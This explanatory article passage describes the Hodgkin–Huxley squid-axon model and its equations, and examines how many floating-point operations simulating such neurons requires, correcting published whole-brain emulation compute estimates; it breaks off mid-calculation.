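# The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron model as a benchmark for brain emulation and brain-compute estimates

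## The Hodgkin–Huxley model and the squid axon experiments behind it

The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses four differential equations to describe the electrical behaviour of a nerve membrane, including how it produces an action potential, or spike. A spike is a voltage pulse, about a millisecond long, that most neurons use to signal. The British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built the model from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. An axon is the long fibre that carries spikes away from a nerve cell's body. *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) set out the equations and showed that they reproduce the spike. The work earned each man a share of the 1963 Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine.

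One way to estimate the computing power needed to simulate a brain is to multiply the amount needed for one neuron by the number of neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on a squid nerve, is used in such estimates because it is the standard detailed description of a neuron's membrane. Computation is counted in FLOP, which are single floating-point arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s means such operations per second. The most often quoted count for the model is about 1,200 FLOP for each simulated millisecond of one neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) and Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation both use the number of operations needed to run the model's equations, and the resulting figures for a brain range from about 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP/s, a factor of 100,000.

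A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to match outward results. They also argue that an emulator's builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the whole brain. The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley equations are the best-known candidate for such a rule for a patch of nerve membrane.

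### Measuring the currents

A nerve membrane separates two salt solutions. Sodium is more concentrated outside the fibre and potassium inside, and at rest the inside is some tens of millivolts below the outside. By the late 1940s Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that sodium entering the fibre causes the upstroke of a spike and that potassium leaving causes the downstroke. This is hard to check in a firing axon because the currents change the voltage, the voltage changes how easily ions cross the membrane, and that changes the currents again.

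The voltage clamp breaks this loop. An amplifier compares the membrane voltage with a value the experimenter has set, and injects whatever current keeps the two equal. The injected current matches the current crossing the membrane, so recording it measures the membrane current. *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022) recounts that George Marmont built the device while working with the biophysicist Kenneth Cole, and that Hodgkin learned the design on a visit to Cole in 1948. Cole measured voltage and passed current through the same wire, which polarised and distorted the larger currents. Hodgkin's version used a separate wire for each task.

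The electrode ran for more than a centimetre inside the axon and short-circuited it lengthwise, so the whole stretch had the same voltage and no current flowed along it. While the voltage was held constant, no current went into charging the membrane either, which left only the current carried by ions crossing the membrane. When the experimenters raised the voltage by 65 mV and held it there, they saw an inward current that grew smoothly and faded within milliseconds, then an outward current that lasted as long as they held the voltage.

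To find out which ions carried which part, they changed the seawater around the axon. Replacing all the sodium with choline, which does not pass through the sodium pathway, abolished the early inward current. It also raised the resistance of the bath, so they could not just subtract one record from the other. They turned to seawater with 10% or 30% of the normal sodium and made three assumptions: the potassium current is the same in both solutions, the sodium current keeps its time course and only shrinks by a constant factor k, and potassium has not yet begun to flow when the sodium current reaches a third of its peak. The early part of the records then gives k, and the rest is algebra. If I is the ionic current in normal seawater and I′ the current in diluted seawater, then I − I′ = (1 − k)·I_Na, so

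I_Na = (I − I′)/(1 − k),

and the potassium current is whatever remains. The assumptions held up reasonably well. The voltage at which the early current reversed direction shifted with dilution by almost exactly the amount that the Nernst equation, the standard formula for an ion's equilibrium voltage, gives for sodium. By the axon numbers that Brown tallied, only 19 axons supplied the data for the five 1952 papers, most of them from the summer of 1949.

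### The four equations

Dividing each current by the voltage that drives it gives a conductance: how easily that ion crosses the membrane, the inverse of resistance. Hodgkin and Huxley then wrote the total current I through a square centimetre of membrane as

```
I = C·dV/dt + g_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + g_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + g_L·(V − V_L)

dm/dt = α_m(1 − m) − β_m·m
dh/dt = α_h(1 − h) − β_h·h
dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n·n
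```

In the top line, C·dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, which behaves like a capacitor. The next two terms are the sodium and potassium currents, and the last is a small leak of chloride and other ions. By Ohm's law, each ionic current is a conductance times the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which that ion has no net flow. The constants g_Na and g_K are the maximum sodium and potassium conductances, which m, h and n scale down.

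These three are gating variables, numbers between 0 and 1. In modern terms each is the fraction of an ion channel's gates of one kind that are open. The variable m opens the sodium pathway, h falls as a slower process called inactivation shuts it, and n opens the potassium pathway. Each α is the rate at which closed gates open and each β the rate at which open ones close, and both depend on voltage alone:

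```
α_m = 0.1(V + 25)/(exp((V + 25)/10) − 1)      β_m = 4·exp(V/18)
α_h = 0.07·exp(V/20)                          β_h = 1/(exp((V + 30)/10) + 1)
α_n = 0.01(V + 10)/(exp((V + 10)/10) − 1)     β_n = 0.125·exp(V/80)
```

The rates are per millisecond at 6.3 °C, and they triple for every 10 °C of warming.

The 1952 paper uses different sign conventions from the modern form of the model. In the paper, V is the displacement from the resting voltage, depolarization (a move of the membrane voltage toward zero, the direction that triggers spikes) is negative, and inward current is positive. The modern convention measures the voltage inside relative to outside, so depolarization raises it. The constants translate as follows, with the modern values taken from Brown.

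| Constant | 1952 convention | Modern convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resting voltage | 0 mV | −65 mV |
| Sodium equilibrium | −115 mV | +50 mV |
| Potassium equilibrium | +12 mV | −77 mV |
| Leak equilibrium | −10.6 mV | −54.4 mV |
| Maximum sodium conductance | 120 mS/cm² | same |
| Maximum potassium conductance | 36 mS/cm² | same |
| Leak conductance | 0.3 mS/cm² | same |
| Membrane capacitance | 1 µF/cm² | same |

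The resting potassium conductance can be calculated from the model's rate equations. At rest V = 0, so α_n = 0.1/(e − 1) = 0.058 and β_n = 0.125. The variable n settles where opening and closing balance, at α_n/(α_n + β_n) = 0.058/0.183, or about 0.32. The value measured on one axon was 0.315. The fourth power of n is about 0.010, so the resting conductance is about one percent of the maximum of 36 mS/cm², or 0.37 mS/cm². Raising n to the fourth power magnifies rounding errors. Brown puts n at "about 0.4" at rest, which would imply 0.92 mS/cm², two and a half times the correct value.

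The same calculation for sodium gives m ≈ 0.05, h ≈ 0.60 and a conductance of only 0.011 mS/cm². Multiplying each conductance by its driving voltage gives an outward potassium current of 4.4 µA/cm² and inward sodium and leak currents of 1.2 and 3.2 µA/cm². The outward and inward currents cancel, as they must for the membrane to stay at rest.

### What was fitted and what was known

Apart from Ohm's law, most of these equations are curve fitting. After a step up in voltage, the potassium conductance rises along an S-shaped curve, with a delay. After a step back down, it falls as a plain exponential, with no delay. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced both shapes by letting n follow the simplest kind of rate equation and raising it to the fourth power. The rise then follows (1 − e^−t)⁴, which starts slowly, and the fall follows e^−4t, which is a plain exponential. A fifth or sixth power might have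 fitted better, but they decided that the improvement was not worth the extra complication. For sodium, the cube of m was enough, with h accounting for the later decline. They could have replaced m and h with a single variable obeying a second-order equation, but the pair was easier to apply to the data. The formulas for α and β are smooth curves drawn through measured points. The one for α_n also resembles an earlier theoretical equation for a charged particle in an electric field, and the one for β_n is the simplest expression that fitted tolerably.

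Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical interpretation in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar particles are all in the right position. If n is the proportion of particles in position, and the particles move independently, the chance that all four are in position is n⁴. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this interpretation was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane", and said that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the spike equally well.

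Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to be careful. In *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, Huxley (2002) described spikes he had computed by hand from earlier theories. One, published in 1949, closely resembled a real spike, although its theory assumed that carrier molecules ferry ions through the fatty membrane and left out sodium inactivation. The voltage-clamp experiments then showed no sign of the currents that moving carriers would produce, and showed that inactivation does occur. Later work identified the channel proteins and recorded the current through single channels, which showed that the idea of voltage-controlled gates was broadly right. The match between computed and real spikes could not have shown this. Huxley concluded that plausible results from a simulation are not evidence that the theory behind it is correct. Likewise, matching a neuron's output does not show that an emulation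 reproduces its internal dynamics.

### One spike, in order

The spike depends on m responding to voltage much faster than n and h do. At the resting voltage, the rate formulas give about 0.24 ms for m to cover most of the distance to a new value, about 5.5 ms for n and about 8.5 ms for h. As the voltage rises, n and h speed up steadily, while m first slows, to about 0.5 ms at 25 mV above rest, and then speeds up. It remains much faster than the other two throughout.

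In a patch of membrane resting at −65 mV (modern signs), the voltage sinks back after a short shock raises it by 6 mV, but a 7 mV rise makes the patch fire. It fires when the inward sodium current exceeds the outward potassium current. Sodium entering the fibre then raises the voltage, the higher voltage raises m, and more sodium enters, so the voltage rises rapidly toward sodium's equilibrium at +50 mV.

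The voltage stops short because the slower variables, h and n, have had time to respond. The fall in h shuts down the sodium conductance, and the rise in n lets potassium out, which drives the voltage back down. Since n is also slow to fall, the potassium conductance is still high when the voltage returns to its resting level, so the voltage overshoots toward −77 mV. Recovery takes several milliseconds at 6 °C, and during that time h is low, n is high, and the membrane is refractory. Brown reports that in the model a strong second shock produces no spike if it comes 5 ms after the first, and a small spike if it comes at 6 ms.

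### The tests, and the labour of running them

The model became famous because Hodgkin and Huxley took every membrane constant from voltage-clamp records, where spikes cannot occur, and then predicted spikes without adjusting anything. The hardest test was the speed of a spike along the axon. A travelling spike adds a term for current flowing along the inside of the fibre, which turns the first equation into a partial differential equation, too laborious to solve by hand. They therefore assumed that the spike moves at a constant speed without changing shape, which reduces the problem to an ordinary differential equation with the speed as an unknown. They guessed a speed and computed forward. A wrong guess made the computed voltage diverge toward plus or minus infinity, while the right one brought it back to rest. For a fibre whose radius, capacitance and internal resistance they had measured,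 they calculated a speed of 18.8 m/s, 11% below the measured 21.2 m/s.

The equations also gave roughly the right threshold (about 6 mV, against 8 mV in the axon), the right change in spike duration between cold and warm axons, and the refractory period. The calculated peak membrane conductance was between 31 and 53 mS/cm², depending on conditions, compared with the average of 40 that Cole and Howard Curtis measured in 1939. The model also reproduced the seemingly paradoxical spike that follows when the experimenter stops holding the voltage below its resting level.

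The computed spikes had sharper peaks than the recorded ones, which Hodgkin and Huxley attributed to too little delay in the model's potassium conductance. The model also overestimated the potassium exchanged across the membrane per spike, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. More importantly for anyone reusing the model, they limited it to short-term responses of the isolated squid giant axon. They thought other excitable tissues might obey equations of the same form, but that some of the parameters would have to be very different.

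Cambridge's early electronic computer, EDSAC, was out of action for six months, so Huxley did the computations on a Brunsviga, a hand-cranked mechanical calculator. At each step, he estimated the new voltage and gating variables, computed their rates of change, and corrected the estimates, repeating the process until they agreed. Steps ranged from 0.01 ms at the start of a run to 1 ms in the small oscillations after the spike. He left two of the spikes unfinished because the calculations were so laborious.

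Sandberg and Bostrom say a spike took eight hours to compute by hand. Brown supports that figure only for the simpler case, a membrane with one uniform voltage, and qualifies it with "perhaps". The travelling spike took three weeks. Assuming ordinary working days, that is more than ten times as long, entirely because the voltage was allowed to vary along the fibre. Nobody could realistically check the calculations before publication. Cole and colleagues independently confirmed the uniform case by computer in 1955.

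### Other channels and other shapes

The 1952 scheme is easy to extend because the currents add. To include another kind of channel, a modeller adds a term to the first equation, with its own maximum conductance, equilibrium voltage and gating variables, and fits the rates to clamp recordings of that channel. Neuroscientists call models that compute voltage from ionic currents in this way conductance-based. According to CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, an entry in a library of biological models, almost all other ionic-current models of excitable tissue, including heart muscle, have used the form of the 1952 description. ModelDB's *Squid axon (Hodgkin, Huxley 1952) (NEURON)* lists papers that cite the original, including a 1977 model of heart ventricle fibres, a 1994 model of the Purkinje cell (a large, heavily branched neuron of the cerebellum) and many models with calcium channels, which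 the squid equations lack.

The model has also been extended to account for a neuron's shape. A single-compartment model gives the whole neuron one voltage, as the clamp did to the axon. Real neurons have long, branching dendrites, which receive most of their input, and the voltage differs from one branch to another. Wilfrid Rall used cable theory, the mathematics of current leaking from a long conductor, to show that this branching strongly affects how a neuron processes its inputs. According to *Why Are Computational Neuroscience and Systems Biology So Separate?*, he also devised the practical method of computing these effects that underlies the widely used simulators NEURON and GENESIS. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected compartments, each small enough to treat as having one voltage. Each compartment has its own current equation and gating variables, plus a term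 for current from its neighbours, which is proportional to the voltage difference between them. A hundred compartments with squid-type channels therefore require four hundred equations instead of four.

All these models share the assumptions of the original unless their builders change them. The original assumes that the sodium and potassium pathways are independent, influencing each other only through the shared voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley also considered a single pathway that admits sodium first and then switches to potassium, but they rejected the simple form of this idea because the potassium conductance rises too slowly. The model also assumes that the gates within a channel are independent, which allows n⁴ and m³h to be written as plain products. If one gate's opening made the next more likely to open, the products would be wrong, though the equations might still fit the data well enough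 to hide the error. Finally, the equations treat the fraction of open gates as varying smoothly, which makes sense for a large membrane with very many channels but less so for a tiny one, where single channels open and close at random. Whether the fitted curves suit neurons of the mammalian cortex is disputed.

The assumption that voltage is uniform within each compartment is different, because the modeller can relax it by dividing the neuron into smaller compartments. The 1952 equations don't specify how small the compartments should be, and each additional one increases the computation required.

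## What it costs to simulate one neuron: operation counts and timing tests

The figure of 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond comes from a brief estimate by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compared eleven neuron models by counting the arithmetic each one needs. A computer solves a model's equations by updating its variables at intervals of simulated time, called time steps. Izhikevich assumed time steps of fixed length and Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate the updates, which multiplies each variable's current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the variable.

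For the Hodgkin–Huxley model he put one step of 0.1 ms at 120 operations, counting ten for each exponential. Ten steps make a millisecond, so

120 × 10 = 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond,

or 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second. A computer that keeps pace with the neuron in real time therefore has to deliver 1.2 million FLOP/s.

Izhikevich gave no breakdown of the 120 operations, but the figure is easy to check. The six rate formulas contain one exponential each, which makes 60 operations if each exponential counts as ten. The additions, multiplications and divisions in the four equations add about 55 more. Half of the total therefore depends on how many operations an exponential is assumed to take. If it took twenty, the total would be 180 operations per step and 1,800 per millisecond.

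The count covers one patch of membrane with a current flowing into it. It doesn't include dendrites or synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.

### Cheaper models and the twenty firing behaviours

An integrate-and-fire model sums its inputs and emits a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold. With a step of 1 ms, it takes four arithmetic operations and one comparison. Izhikevich's own model, published in 2003, has two equations:

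```
dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bv − u)
when v reaches 30 mV:  v becomes c, and u becomes u + d
```

Here v is the voltage, I the input current and u a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. The constants a, b, c and d set the type of neuron.

| Model | Time step | FLOP per step | FLOP per simulated ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 5 | 5 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 | 13 |
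| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1,200 |

By this count, the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 92 times as many operations as Izhikevich's. Each step takes about nine times as many operations, and the steps are a tenth as long, so the model needs ten times as many of them. Izhikevich reasoned that a model that traces the shape of the spike needs steps much shorter than 1 ms, whereas his own model resets the voltage at the peak.

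He compared the amount of computation each model needs with how many of 20 firing behaviours it can reproduce. Biological neurons show these behaviours in response to simple pulses of injected current. Some neurons fire steadily, some in bursts, and some only once when the current starts. Others slow down under a constant input, or fire when an inhibitory input ends. No single neuron shows all 20, since some exclude each other. A model scores a point for each behaviour that some choice of its parameters produces. The score therefore measures the range of patterns a model can imitate, not how well it predicts when a particular neuron will fire.

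The integrate-and-fire model reproduces three of the 20 features, and Izhikevich called it one of the worst models to use in simulations. His own model reproduces all 20. He wrote that the Hodgkin–Huxley model can too if the modeller tunes its parameters, but his comparison chart leaves some of that model's boxes empty. An empty box could mean only that he had failed to find working parameters in a reasonable time.

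### Choosing the time step by accuracy

Izhikevich chose time steps that he considered reasonably accurate, but he reported no accuracy measurements. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, first worked out which time step each model needs for an accurate solution and then compared how much computation the models required. They tested the Hodgkin–Huxley, Izhikevich and integrate-and-fire models with three numerical methods. The integrate-and-fire model required the least computation, and the other two required similar amounts.

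A later series of tests with a similar design published timings that help explain the result. *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2017) ran the three models in Python with time steps from 0.0001 to 1 ms. A constant current made each model fire steadily at about 70, 90 or 120 spikes per second. The study compared every run with a reference solution of the same model, computed with the shortest step and the most accurate method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta. This method evaluates the equations four times per step, compared with once for Euler's method.

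Izhikevich's model was inaccurate at the 1 ms step used for his count of 13 operations. In 100 ms of simulated time, the reference run produced 11 spikes, while Euler's method produced 9 and Runge–Kutta only 4. The reset causes this inaccuracy. The voltage usually reaches 30 mV between two steps, so every spike adds a small timing error, which the recovery variable carries forward. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no reset, so they avoid this error.

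The 1,200 figure also relies on Izhikevich's assumption of 0.1 ms Euler steps, which are too long to keep the calculation stable during a spike. Near the peak of a spike, the squid membrane's conductance is about 40 mS/cm² and its capacitance is 1 µF/cm², so each Euler step multiplies an error in the voltage by roughly 1 − 40·dt, where dt is the step in milliseconds. At 0.1 ms that factor is −3, so the error triples and changes sign at every step. To keep it from growing, the step has to stay below about 0.05 ms. This is probably why Valadez-Godínez and colleagues list Euler results for the Hodgkin–Huxley model at 0.01 ms and below but none at 0.1 ms. Other methods remain stable at longer steps. Exponential methods, for example, use the fact that each variable decays toward a target value, and *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks* (Tian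 and Zhou, 2020) uses one to run whole networks with large steps. But a stable method can still be inaccurate. In the 2017 tests, a simple exponential method ran at 0.1 ms but produced 7 spikes instead of 8, mostly at the wrong times.

On the scoring system used in 2017, a 0.01 ms step gave the best balance between computation and accuracy for both models, with Euler's method for Hodgkin–Huxley and Runge–Kutta for Izhikevich. Using Izhikevich's counts per step, the Hodgkin–Huxley model then needs 120 × 100 = 12,000 FLOP per simulated millisecond, and the Izhikevich model needs at least 13 × 4 × 100 = 5,200. This reduces the ratio between them from 92 to a little over two. The gap in measured computer time was smaller still, with the Hodgkin–Huxley model taking 24 to 40% longer.

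This near-parity depends heavily on the accuracy required. With Runge–Kutta at 0.1 ms, the Izhikevich model still placed every spike within 2 ms of the reference over a 100 ms run at 70 spikes per second. It ran ten times faster than at 0.01 ms, and about 14 times faster than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The longer step scored worse mainly because it reproduced the voltage curve less closely, and it lost more accuracy on average across all the durations and firing rates.

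### Did the Hodgkin–Huxley model turn out cheaper?

In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020), Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero ranked the Hodgkin–Huxley model as the most accurate of the three models they compared. They also rated it as needing little computation, and Izhikevich's model as needing the most. They concluded that FLOP counts are theoretical rather than practical indicators of how demanding a model is to run.

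The ranking uses a normalised measure of computer time. In the 2017 version, a run's score is its computer time divided by the time of the same model's own reference run. On a 10 ms test, the best Hodgkin–Huxley run took 0.28% of its reference time and the best Izhikevich run took 0.97%. Hodgkin–Huxley got the lower score because its reference run was much slower, even though its best run took 30% longer in seconds. If the 2020 measure works the same way, it doesn't show that a Hodgkin–Huxley simulation finishes sooner, and someone estimating the computing power for a brain needs the absolute computer time.

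Lookup tables also change the ranking. The rates α and β depend only on voltage, so a program can calculate them once at 1 mV intervals and then look them up, as Hodgkin and Huxley suggested. By Izhikevich's count, this halves the arithmetic. In the 2017 timings, tables cut a 100 ms Euler run from 0.031 to 0.023 seconds but lengthened a 10 ms run from 0.0030 to 0.0039 seconds, probably because filling the table takes about 0.002 seconds regardless of the run's length. Rounding the voltage to the nearest stored value also shifts the spikes slightly. The team recommended tables in 2017 but in 2020 judged them more computationally demanding and less accurate. Skocik and Long's finding of comparable computing requirements was for the version with tables.

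All of these tests used regular spiking, one of the simplest behaviours on Izhikevich's list. They don't show what time step is needed for a bursting or resonating neuron, which his model was designed to reproduce. The firing rates also put his model at a disadvantage, because its errors come from resets, and a neuron that fires less often has fewer resets. The 2020 tests added a randomly varying current, which increased both the computation required and the error. Accuracy in these tests means agreement with the exact solution of the same equations. Someone who only wants a network with plausible firing patterns can treat the version with a 1 ms step as the model, and for that purpose Izhikevich's count of 13 operations is fair.

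### From one neuron to a running network

In a network, the membrane equations may be a small part of the bill. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for clock-driven simulation, which updates every neuron at every time step:

cost per simulated second = c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step in seconds, F the number of spikes each neuron fires per second and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron once takes c_U operations, and delivering a spike to one synapse takes c_P. Izhikevich's figure of 120 operations is an estimate of c_U only. With 0.1 ms steps, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 spike deliveries per second. An event-driven simulation updates a neuron only when a spike occurs, but it needs an exact solution for the time between spikes, which the Hodgkin–Huxley equations don't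 have.

Similarly, *Simulation Neurotechnologies for Advancing Brain Research* benchmarked the NEURON simulator in 2016 on networks of 500 to 100,000 cells and found that Izhikevich neurons ran only slightly faster than single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons.

The largest Hodgkin–Huxley network that Sandberg and Bostrom found ran in 2006 on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. It had 22 million neurons of six compartments each, joined by 11 billion synapses. The part of the machine it used had a nominal capacity of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom divided this capacity by the number of neurons to get 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron.

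That is suspiciously low. It is less than half of Izhikevich's figure for one compartment with no synapses, and these neurons had six compartments and 500 synapses each. The division leaves out the slowdown, the number of seconds of computer time per simulated second. Each simulated second took 5,942 seconds, or about an hour and forty minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom report this time too, but their figure per neuron doesn't include it. Running in real time would require

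(11.5 × 10¹² / 22 × 10⁶) × 5,942 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

of nominal capacity per neuron. Even this assumes that the speed keeps rising in proportion to the number of processors. In the 2006 tests it did so up to 4,096 processors, but at 8,192 an overhead of 23% had appeared.

An older simulation in the roadmap gives a similar result. It modelled 16 Purkinje cells and 244,000 of the small granule cells that send them signals. On a Cray computer with a nominal speed of 76.8 billion FLOP/s, it ran 4,500 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would therefore take about 1.4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per neuron.

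### Where the extra capacity goes

At Izhikevich's rate, six compartments need 7.2 million FLOP/s, and the Blue Gene requirement is more than 400 times that estimate. The extra compartments alone shouldn't explain the gap, since *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) describes numerical schemes whose work grows only in proportion to the size of the neuron model.

Most of the computing load in the 2006 run came from the synapses. Each synapse had three variables, its conductance and two that tracked how recent use had weakened or strengthened it. If updating all three took ten operations every 0.1 ms, the 500 synapses of one neuron would need 50 million FLOP/s, seven times as much as its membrane. On this rough guess, the neuron would need 57 million FLOP/s in total, and a factor of about 50 would remain.

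Much of the remainder is probably unused processor capacity. Nominal capacity is what a machine could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy, and brain simulations use only a small fraction of it. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a spiking network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. They sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), or 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2,200 PFLOP/s. The share on a 2006 machine may well have been different.

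Feng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to communication and memory. Spikes travel between processors in small messages, 357 bytes on average in their run, but network links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. A 357-byte message would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. When a spike arrives, the neurons it affects are scattered across memory, so the processor spends its time fetching data. Two spikes may also reach the same neuron at once, so the program has to stop its parallel threads from overwriting each other's results.

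Handling synapses and messages better can make a simulation much faster. The roadmap describes a later Blue Gene simulation of 8 million Izhikevich neurons with 6,300 synapses each, over four times as many synapses in total as the 2006 network. On 4,096 processors, it ran only ten times slower than real time. Its builders had optimised the synaptic updates and bundled all the spikes going from one node to another into a single message. The simpler neurons and a low firing rate also helped, so the neuron model alone doesn't explain the gain.

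### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The best-documented recent run with detailed neurons is a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced with its American partners. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes each neuron as a tree of many compartments, in which the simulation tracks ion flows and membrane voltage. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes and ran at an estimated 7.31 PFLOP/s. It ran about 32 times slower than real time, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

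If the speed and the slowdown belong to the same run, each neuron took

(7.31 × 10¹⁵ / 9 × 10⁶) × 32 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

per simulated second. That is more than 20,000 times Izhikevich's 1.2 million and eight times the Blue Gene figure. The true increase over Blue Gene is larger, since the Fugaku number estimates the arithmetic performed and the Blue Gene number is nominal capacity. Each mouse neuron has about 2,900 synapses, nearly six times as many as in the 2006 network.

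Simulations on graphics processors (GPUs) have reached far more neurons. Feng and colleagues cite one, CerebroSim, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. These neuron counts are a poor guide to how much computation a neuron needs. CerebroSim ran at 24.44 PFLOP/s, which works out to only 0.28 million FLOP/s per neuron. Like the roadmap's 0.5 million, that figure is per second of computer time, so it has to be multiplied by the slowdown to estimate the computation a neuron needs per second of simulated time.

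## From one neuron to a whole brain: the 2008 roadmap and Carlsmith's 2020 estimate

Simulating a brain of a hundred billion neurons takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at the Hodgkin–Huxley count of 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) rounded this figure to 10^17 and used it as the top of his plausible range. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave a total of 10^22 FLOP/s for conductance-based equations in 10,000 compartments per neuron.

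The two reports also had different aims. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know what it would take to emulate a brain, including its internal dynamics. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks with the right software, even if that software worked differently from the brain.

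### The eleven levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom sort possible emulations into eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The model consists of high-level information-processing modules at level 1, connected brain regions at level 2, and groups of neurons with averaged activity at level 3. Levels 7 to 11 add, in turn, proteins and gene expression, the states of protein complexes, their distribution inside the cell, individual molecules, and quantum interactions. They estimate that the computing demand rises from 10^15 FLOP/s at level 3 to 10^43 at level 10. The finer levels need more computing power but less understanding, because the mechanics of molecules is well known while the functions of brain regions are not.

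An emulation can stop at one of these levels only if the finer detail below it makes no difference to the behaviour above it. Physicists call this scale separation. A laser has it, so a model can accurately predict the light's large-scale patterns without tracking single atoms, whereas turbulent fluid lacks it, so a model has to include the smallest eddies. Nobody has shown that the brain has such a cut-off, or at which level it would be. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on levels 4 to 6.

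Level 4 is the spiking neural network. It tracks when each neuron fires and how the state of each synapse changes, using integrate-and-fire or other simplified single-compartment neurons.

Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the types and states of the membrane's ion channels, along with its currents, voltages and ion concentrations. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, or extended versions of them, run inside each compartment at this level, but they are not a level themselves. Carlsmith estimated the compute for a network of single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which falls between levels 4 and 5 because it has ion channels but no dendrites.

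The number of compartments depends on how quickly voltage fades along a dendrite. The length constant is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37% of its starting value. Modellers often make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of that length, so that the voltages in neighbouring compartments differ by about 5%. Typical length constants of 2 to 5 mm would allow compartments of 100 to 200 micrometres, but the short distances between branches in heavily branched neurons require compartments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom used the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, which gives 10^4 per neuron and 10^15 per brain. They allowed ten variables per compartment, compared with four in the squid model.

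Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry. With 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments, the model has 10^18 quantities to update.

| Level | Items to update | FLOP per item | Time steps per second | Printed total, FLOP/s | Projected year, $1 million machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
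| 5, electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 per ms | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |

The earlier year in each pair comes from extrapolating the price of supercomputers, and the later one from extrapolating the price of ordinary computers. Memory is a much smaller obstacle. Level 5 needs 10,000 terabytes at one byte per variable, only 2,000 more than level 4.

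### Redoing the arithmetic

The level 5 total is ten times what its inputs give. The cost of 10^3 FLOP is per simulated millisecond, and a second has 1,000 milliseconds, so

10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP per ms × 10^3 ms per second = 10^21 FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom instead multiplied by 10^4, the number of 0.1 ms steps in a second. The per-millisecond cost already includes ten such steps, so the calculation counts them twice. They may have mislabelled the cost and meant 10^3 FLOP per step, which would suit a membrane with many more kinds of channel than the squid's. The printed total is also close to the cost of the plain squid equations at 0.01 ms, the shorter step that the accuracy tests supported for Euler's method. At 12,000 FLOP per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments, that cost is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. So 10^22 may be a reasonable figure, but it doesn't follow from the stated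 inputs.

The printed level 4 total of 10^18, by contrast, is too low, because its inputs multiply to 10^19. With both totals corrected, level 5 needs 100 times as much compute as level 4, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the printed figures.

An appendix to the roadmap has a separate Hodgkin–Huxley estimate: 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, at "1200 FLOPS each", for a total of 1.2 × 10^18. This treats Izhikevich's 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second, although the roadmap gives the correct unit in its own list of neuron models. The inputs give

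10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 × 1,000 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s,

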